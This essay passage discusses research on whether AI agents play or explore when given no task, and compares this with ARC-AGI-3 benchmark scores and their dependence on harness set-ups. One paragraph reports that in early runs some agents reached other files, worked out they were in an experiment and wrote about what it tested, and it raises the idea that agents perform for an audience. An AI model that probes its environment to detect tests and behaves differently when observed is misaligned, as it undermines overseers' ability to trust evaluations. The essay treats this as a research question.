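This is a good reply to the claim that the agents were only repeating old text, but it doesn't settle why they played. Copying alone doesn't rule out play, since children also copy most of their games. But a model trained on stories might also produce what a lively character would do if left alone on an island, and that character could learn how the rock works along the way. Cloos and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism, and they leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything.

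An agent may also perform for an audience. In early runs, before the researchers blocked the agents' access to other files, some agents worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. A partial test would be to let an agent end its run permanently, with no message urging it to continue. If it kept playing, that would at least show that it preferred playing to stopping.

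### Records to read and nothing to do

Other agents without a task have been much less adventurous. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes language-model agents that had access to public-service records and could do what they liked. The agents read the records in nearly all the open-ended runs, but they produced a document or other work, or set themselves a task, in only 18.7%. In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in a setting without the records. Perhaps agents are more likely to see official records than an island as somebody else's job.

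This pattern reversed when the agents were given an explicit task. They produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half, even though the task was to summarise them. Having a goal made these agents explore less and probably do the job worse.

*Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues, 2026) followed up the island study with much sparser settings. It gave three small models descriptions of eight worlds, such as an empty grid, a room with wooden blocks and string, or "(nothing)". The models answered either directly or through a procedure that rewrote a summary up to four times. After each rewrite, another model judged whether the summary was coherent, defensible and new. The final instruction said there was no task, goal or reward.

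The models took some action in 23 of 24 direct answers, but in 36 of 48 answers that went through the procedure. In one world, the rules allowed a single irreversible move and offered no way to win. Answering directly, one of Google's models made the move "simply because the rules permit it". After the procedure, it chose not to move and explained why. Sarhan and colleagues suspect that the demand for a defensible answer was partly responsible, since an act done for no reason is hard to defend. If they are right, checking every step for a justification could suppress play.

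The evidence for this is thin. Only one author judged which answers contained an action, and the instruction ended by telling the model to decide what to do and do it. Sarhan and colleagues also compared the results with the French writer Roger Caillois's conditions for play, which include that play be free and follow rules. The models invented 13 named rules and often kept using them, but nothing they did could change the worlds, so no rule could be tested. The models were also not strictly free, because they had been told to act. Sarhan and colleagues call the result a second form of goal-free behaviour rather than play.

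### Games with a hidden goal

The best-known test of exploration in AI agents hides the goal instead of removing it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the test of that name, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each game has several levels on a grid of coloured cells. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. For each level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard:

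score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the agent needs)²

On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. People can solve every game, but the best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Scores then rose quickly, partly because of how developers connected their models to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that letting a model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories raised scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% on the same set-up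 and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. With the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%. Because the set-up affects scores so much, these figures shouldn't be read as gains over Astra's 62.7%. But AI agents can now explore an unfamiliar game, work out its aim and win about as efficiently as people do.

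A perfect score on the test does not show whether an agent would explore if it had no reason to. Every model in the launch version received the instruction "Your goal is to win." The abilities listed for testing included goal-setting, but agents had to find the goal the designers had chosen. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have closed-ended goals and is considering how to test open-ended innovation.

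The formula also penalises play. Suppose a person needs 20 actions to finish a level, and an agent could finish it in 20 too but spends another 20 knocking a block against a wall to watch it bounce. The agent's score for the level falls from 100% to 25%. Anything it learns from the bouncing helps its score only to the extent that it saves actions on later levels.

Opus 4.7 scored almost nothing on these games in May, yet it spent 30 hours on the island doing activities it chose itself. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the games but was much less active on the island. The comparison is weak because both scores are too close to zero for their order to mean much, and because the island gave its agents named objects, a memory and tools for writing programs. Putting GPT-6.2 on the island with no task would be more informative. It had a perfect score on the games, so if it mostly sat idle, it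 would be very good at finding other people's goals but little inclined to invent its own.
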